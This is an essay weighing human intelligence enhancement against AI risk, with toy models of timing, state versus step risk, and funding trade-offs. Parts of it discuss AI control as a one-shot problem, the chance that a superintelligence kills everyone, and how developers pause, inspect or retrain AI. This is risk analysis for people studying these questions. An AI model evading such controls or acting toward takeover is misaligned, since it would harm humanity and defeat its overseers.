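In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that it matters when a technology arrives and who develops it, even if every possible technology arrives in the end. This is his reply to the common objection that steering technology is futile because somebody will eventually develop anything feasible. He recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the idea, gives the example of promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

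The same introduction quotes a 2002 article in which Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation among the technologies to pursue "as vigorously as possible". He also wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) to come early then. By 2014 he saw strong reasons to prefer that it come later, mainly because researchers would have more time to work out how to control it.

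Bostrom uses superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology to show why order matters. A superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them from a superintelligence. People would therefore have to survive both dangers in turn if nanotechnology came first, but only one if superintelligence came first and went well.

The right order is less obvious for enhancement and AI, because each might make the other safer. Enhanced researchers might find better ways to control AI, while a well-behaved superintelligence could remove the dangers of genetic enhancement. Let *E* be the risk of catastrophe from enhancement if it comes first, *A* the risk from AI without enhanced people, and *A*′ the risk from AI with them. If the risks are small enough to add together, enhancement should come first when

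*A* − *A*′ > *E*

If enhancement carried a 1 per cent risk and reduced the risk from AI from 20 per cent to 15 per cent, enhancement should come first. But it could also increase the risk from AI if enhanced people mostly made AI arrive sooner.

### The danger of waiting

Other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, could happen while the world waits for selected children to grow up. Bostrom calls these state risks, because they come from remaining in a certain state and grow with the time spent in it. A step risk comes from a transition and hardly depends on how long the transition takes, just as running through a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger. He thinks creating superintelligence might be a step risk, whose size would depend on how well people had prepared.

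If the state risk is *h* per year and the wait lasts *t* years, then

chance of surviving both = (1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − step risk)

Suppose AI built today would carry a step risk of 20 per cent, and people could instead wait 25 years to build it. At a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year, waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the step risk below about 18 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a catastrophe during the wait is 22 per cent, so waiting would be a mistake even if it made AI perfectly safe.

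Bostrom considers the state risks before AI low compared with the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a post from an online reading group on his book, raises the "Great Filter" as a counterargument. Astronomers see no civilisations elsewhere, so something may stop most civilisations from spreading. An AI that had destroyed its makers might itself spread and be visible, which suggests that the usual cause is some other catastrophe. But the filter could also lie in the past. If life very rarely begins, the absence of visible civilisations is no reason to expect a catastrophe in the next 25 years.

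People who care mainly about those alive today have another reason to want advanced AI sooner, because many people now living will die during a long wait and advanced AI might have cured them. The formula covers only the survival of humanity, so it leaves out these deaths.

### Foresight and trial and error

Bostrom expects enhancement to help with controlling AI more than with building it. Developers can build a system, see where it fails and try again, so time and experiments partly make up for a lack of brilliance. Controlling a superintelligence depends more on theory and foresight, because people may get only one attempt. He adds that a more intelligent society is more likely to understand why control matters.

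Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who once worked at MIRI according to Mother Jones (2026), makes a similar argument in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification. He calls controlling AI a "one-shot" problem. He also argues that doing good usually takes more knowledge than doing harm, so new ideas should increase people's power to do good more than their power to do harm. For example, anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon must know where to cut and what to do next.

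Much of this depends on whether researchers can learn to control a superintelligence by studying weaker AI, whose failures people can survive. If they can, control research also advances by trial and error, and enhancement has less of an advantage there. In a companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen writes that experiments on present systems reveal little, because most important problems will appear only in far more capable ones. Many safety researchers evidently disagree, since they spend their time on such experiments. Neither side can prove its case before the more capable systems exist.

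Benson-Tilsen also applies the reversal test to the whole of humanity. Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the safest. He admits that this is not a proof, and his second essay includes the counterargument that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could weaken them. The premise that lower intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk is also doubtful, because a population with too few able engineers to build advanced AI would be in no danger from it.

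### Enhancement as a use for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, is the best-known supporter of enhancement as a response to AI. He and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. MIRI's essay *The problem* calls on people not to build one, at least until there is a scientific consensus that they can do so without destroying themselves. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Yudkowsky regards human enhancement as a main way out of the danger, or even the main one, once a halt has given people more time. He mostly hopes that much more intelligent people would solve the control problem.

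The AI Futures Project proposes a delay until 2040 to allow more general preparation. Its researchers told Axios' *First look* (2026) that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

In his *FAQ* on whether enhancement would come too late, Benson-Tilsen compares halting AI development to bailing water out of a leaking boat. Bailing helps for a while, but someone also has to patch the hull. The patch he proposes is strong reprogenetics, the use of genetics and reproductive technology to raise children's expected intelligence by roughly 30 to 50 IQ points. Gains that large would need methods such as repeated selection or large-scale editing. He concedes that if dangerous AI arrives within 15 years, reprogenetics will be "almost totally useless".

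He argues that the work is still worthwhile because nobody can be sure AI will arrive so soon. Suppose that in each year there is a chance *h* that AI arrives, given that it has not arrived already, and that faster research on reprogenetics would let enhanced people save the world in year 40 instead of year 50. The benefit is the chance that AI would have arrived in between:

benefit = (1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

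If the chance of advanced AI arriving is 5 per cent a year, faster research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent a year, it lowers it by about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen calls 10 per cent an extremely aggressive assumption, since it implies even odds of AI within seven years, but some current forecasts expect AI even sooner. At 20 per cent a year, which implies even odds within about three years, the benefit falls to roughly one chance in 8,000. The formula also assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed. If they had a one in ten chance of succeeding, all these benefits would be a tenth as large.

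Benson-Tilsen hopes that enhancement would also weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of exceptionally able people were already curing diseases, companies would find it harder to justify building dangerous AI to do it faster. He expects this effect to be fairly small, because many developers want money or status and would find another justification. AI would also be cheaper to copy than a scientist and wouldn't take twenty years to mature.

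### If enhancement speeds up everything equally

The obvious objection is that more intelligent people would also build AI faster. A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that, without enhancement, AI would be ready in year 40 and a reliable way of controlling it would be ready in year 60 (both dates are invented). If researchers make steady progress on both, they will have done two thirds of the control work by the time AI arrives.

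Now suppose that enhanced people start work in year 25 and double the speed of both kinds of research. AI arrives in year 32.5, and researchers have still done exactly two thirds of the control work. The dates don't affect this result. If building AI takes *B* units of work, controlling it takes *C*, and researchers do *b* and *c* units of each per year, then

share of control work done when AI arrives = (*c*/*b*) × (*B*/*C*)

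If enhancement speeds up building and control equally, it multiplies *b* and *c* by the same number, which cancels out. Enhancement therefore helps only if it speeds up control more than building, or if AI development stays halted while the control work continues.

| Scenario | AI ready (year) | Control ready (year) | Control work done when AI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enhancement | 40 | 60 | 67% |
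| Both twice as fast from year 25 | 32.5 | 42.5 | 67% |
| Building 2 times as fast, control 1.5 times | 32.5 | 48.3 | 60% |
| Building 1.2 times as fast, control 3 times | 37.5 | 36.7 | 100% |
| AI halted until control is ready, no enhancement | After 60 | 60 | 100% |
| AI halted until control is ready, control twice as fast from year 25 | After 42.5 | 42.5 | 100% |

The advantage that control needs grows the longer enhanced people take to arrive. If they start work in year *s*, control is ready first only if

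speed-up of control / speed-up of building > (60 − *s*)/(40 − *s*)

The ratio must exceed 1.5 if they start now, 2.3 if they start in year 25 and 5 if they start in year 35.

With a complete halt, enhancement doesn't need to favour control to help. It shortens the necessary halt from 60 years to 42.5, which governments might find easier to maintain. Enhancement therefore makes more sense alongside a halt than as a substitute for one.

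An equal speed-up does leave governments with 7.5 fewer years to pass laws and negotiate treaties, as in the second row of the table. *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that this work depends largely on explaining the danger and giving politicians time to absorb it, and that most people already alive would not be enhanced. On the other hand, an earlier transition leaves less time for nuclear war and other state risks. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, 7.5 fewer years of exposure would avoid about 0.7 percentage points of risk.

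### Can a few IQ points favour control enough?

A small rise in average intelligence has its largest proportional effect at the top, so enhancement could favour control if controlling AI needs rarer ability than advancing it. Benson-Tilsen lists control's need for rarer ability as a reason to worry about modest gains. He writes that many moderately able people can work on AI in parallel, while progress on control depends on a few who are exceptionally able.

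The table below tests the idea under assumptions that strongly favour enhancement. It assumes that progress in building AI is proportional to the number of people with an IQ above 130, that progress in controlling AI is proportional to the number above 160, and that every researcher comes from a generation in which the given share of births involved embryo selection. Each figure is the factor by which enhancement would speed up control, divided by the factor by which it would speed up building.

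| Average gain per selected child | 2.8% of births | 10% of births | 50% of births |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.16 |
| 6 points | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.77 |
| 12 points | 1.42 | 2.18 | 3.75 |
| 30 points | 13 | 23 | 31 |

In the example, people who start work in year 25 need a ratio above 2.3. Today's embryo selection has a theoretical gain of about 4 to 7 points with three to ten embryos. Even if half of all births were selected, a gain of 7 points would give a ratio of only 2.0. A gain of 12 points would be enough if somewhat more than a tenth of births were selected, and a gain of 30 would be enough at the present share of births from IVF. The benefits advocates expect from gains of two standard deviations or more therefore don't apply, even on a reduced scale, to the embryo selection now on sale.

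Small gains are not much of a danger either. Under the same assumptions, a 6-point gain in 2.8 per cent of births would bring AI forward by about seven months, from year 40 to the middle of year 39. The true effect would be smaller, since most researchers in year 25 would still come from generations without selection.

A commenter under the essay is more hopeful about moderate gains. The commenter argues that humans are a young species, only just intelligent enough to have technology, so an average rise of 20 or 30 IQ points might greatly improve how well people cope with hard problems. That is possible, but the whole population would have to change, and raising every child's IQ by 30 points is far beyond any method in use.

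### What would enhanced people choose to work on?

The model also assumes that enhanced people would split between building AI and controlling it in the same proportions as researchers do now. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists several reasons why more of them might choose building. AI companies pay well and would recruit them, and children who like technical puzzles may find AI attractive anyway. Control research offers slower progress and fewer clear successes. Benson-Tilsen does not endorse every argument on his list, but says some give him "real pause".

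A halt might not solve this problem. He distinguishes "Red" research, which trains known kinds of AI at ever larger scale, from "Blue" research, which looks for fundamentally new ideas. Governments can find Red research by its large data centres, but a few people with ordinary computers can do Blue research. Blue research also depends more on difficult ideas, so enhanced people would most speed up the kind of research that a halt is least able to stop.

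This weakens Bostrom's claim that enhancement naturally favours control. His claim fits Red research well, because more experiments and computing power can replace insight in that work. If scaling up present methods can produce advanced AI, enhancement would speed up building it only a little, but AI would probably also arrive before the children grew up. If advanced AI needs new ideas, the children have more time to grow up first, but they could also supply those ideas.

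Exceptional ability has not so far led many people to work on AI risk. A commenter under the essay estimated that about 7.5 million people have an IQ above 145 and noted that almost none of them work on the problem. If intelligence made people recognise the danger and act on it, some of them should already have done so. Benson-Tilsen argued in his first essay that more intelligent AI researchers would be quicker to see the danger and stop. That might be true of people far more able than today's researchers, but there is no sign of it in the range that embryo selection could reach.

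### Intelligence without better morals

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that raising intelligence could increase the risk of catastrophe even without AI. As science advances, small groups can make weapons that once only states could build, and a single successful attack could kill millions. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science and give more people the ability to misuse it. They therefore see a reason to oppose cognitive enhancement unless it comes with moral enhancement, an improvement in people's motives. They think moral enhancement is possible in principle but probably distant, and do not claim that cognitive enhancement would be harmful on balance.

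Savulescu's view here is compatible with his principle that parents should choose the child with the best prospects, because higher intelligence could be good for each child but still dangerous when many people have it.

This danger also depends on the size of the gain. Suppose that a small fraction of people with an IQ above 145 would try to cause a catastrophe, and that enhancement doesn't change the fraction. If 2.8 per cent of births had a gain of 6 points, the number of people who would try would rise by 7 per cent. With a gain of 30 points, it would rise more than fourfold. There would also be more able people working on defences, but they would have to stop every attack to prevent a catastrophe. A gain large enough to help with AI would therefore be large enough for Persson and Savulescu's argument to matter.

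Benson-Tilsen illustrates the problem with a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control, in which case the danger would be small. Benson-Tilsen hopes in the *FAQ* that if enough people use strong enhancement, some of the resulting children will happen to be wise and persistent as well as brilliant. He does not propose selecting for wisdom, which nobody can yet measure well.

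Enhanced people could also form a close group whose members share the same mistakes. The second essay considers the possibility that such a group would be overconfident about AI and that everyone else would trust the group too much. If one country kept a strong enhancement method to itself, a rival might rush to build AI to avoid falling behind, even before the children grew up. Wide access would reduce both dangers, but it would also give the method to people with bad intentions.

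### Are enhanced people easier to live with than AI?

Beren Millidge argues in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) that greatly enhanced people would be harder to control than AI. Developers choose what an AI learns from and can read some of its reasoning. They can also pause it, restore an earlier version, or retrain it. Nobody can do these things to a person, and some people are already capable of elaborate betrayals. He concludes that if researchers can't make AI safe with these tools, they have no hope of making enhanced people safe.

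The forum user kh replies in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* that parents and teachers have long experience of raising humans, most of whom strongly object to killing or robbing others. A somewhat modified human would probably keep similar values. An AI trained from scratch might not have those values to begin with, so its developers need better tools than parents do. Enhanced people would also need the same air, food and climate as everyone else, so they would have a reason to keep the world habitable.

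| | Gradual biological enhancement | Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to try an improved version | About 20 years to see the adult result | Hours to days to release a new model |
| Correcting a mistake | Impossible in a living person, but parents can stop using the method | Possible, if developers notice the mistake and still control every copy |
| Motives | Human, including selfishness and kindness | Shaped by training |
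| Spread of a fault | Varies from person to person | The same in every copy |
| Inspecting thoughts | Barely possible | Partly possible |
| Who controls it | Many families | Possibly a single company |

The clearest disagreement is about variety among enhanced people. Millidge sees it as a weakness, because every enhanced person may turn out differently, while developers have to get only one AI right and can then copy it. A commenter under kh's reply sees it as a safeguard. If one enhanced person in a hundred were a psychopath, the other 99 could restrain that person, but a fault in an AI would be present in all its copies, so there might be no healthy majority to contain it. The safeguard would be weaker if laboratories enhanced many children from a few founders, because the genetic variants those children shared could have the same hidden effect on all of them.

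The slow pace of biology gives governments time to respond. Millidge himself estimates that the strongest methods will take 15 to 30 years to come into wide use, and that the children will then need at least 20 years to grow up. He expects large effects after 40 to 50 years in all. Teachers and neighbours would know the first enhanced people as children long before any of them held power. kh adds that biology limits enhancement because brains can't grow much larger and only so many helpful variants exist, whereas a company can keep adding computers.

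Millidge's argument is about people with IQs of perhaps 300, millions of them produced each year in artificial wombs. It barely applies to embryo selection, which will produce children with scores that many living people already have. It applies much better to repeated selection and large-scale editing. These are also the methods that might help with AI, so their supporters can't answer him by saying that small gains are safe.

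kh doesn't claim that the human path would be harmless. If enhanced people killed everyone else, kh would regard that as very bad but still as a human future, and prefer it for that reason to one in which AI replaced humanity. Someone who mainly wants people now alive and their children to survive would see little difference.

### Money for enhancement or for safety research

In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement deserves more money because so few people work on it. He asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third person trying to speed up human enhancement. Early members of a field can often do work that nobody else would have done. He regrets spending years on the control problem instead of starting on enhancement a decade ago.

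Someone replying under *HIA and X-risk part 2* guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five to ten years. The children would then need 20 or more years to grow up, so the money would begin to affect AI after about 30 years.

Let *p* be the chance that AI has still not arrived when the enhanced people start work. Funding enhancement is better than funding safety research only if, when the enhanced people do arrive in time, it achieves more than 1/*p* times as much for the same money. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, *p* after 30 years is 21 per cent, so enhancement has to achieve about five times as much. At 10 per cent a year, *p* is 4 per cent and the multiple rises to about 24. A small, neglected field might achieve five times as much, but 24 times is much harder to believe.

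The choice between enhancement and AI safety matters for donors and researchers who want to reduce the risk from AI. Parents who buy embryo selection don't face it, since few of them would otherwise have given the money to AI safety. Benson-Tilsen tells donors and researchers that pausing AI development is also a top priority. The arithmetic supports him, because a policy that cut the yearly chance of advanced AI from 10 to 5 per cent would make it five times as likely that enhanced children grow up before it arrives.
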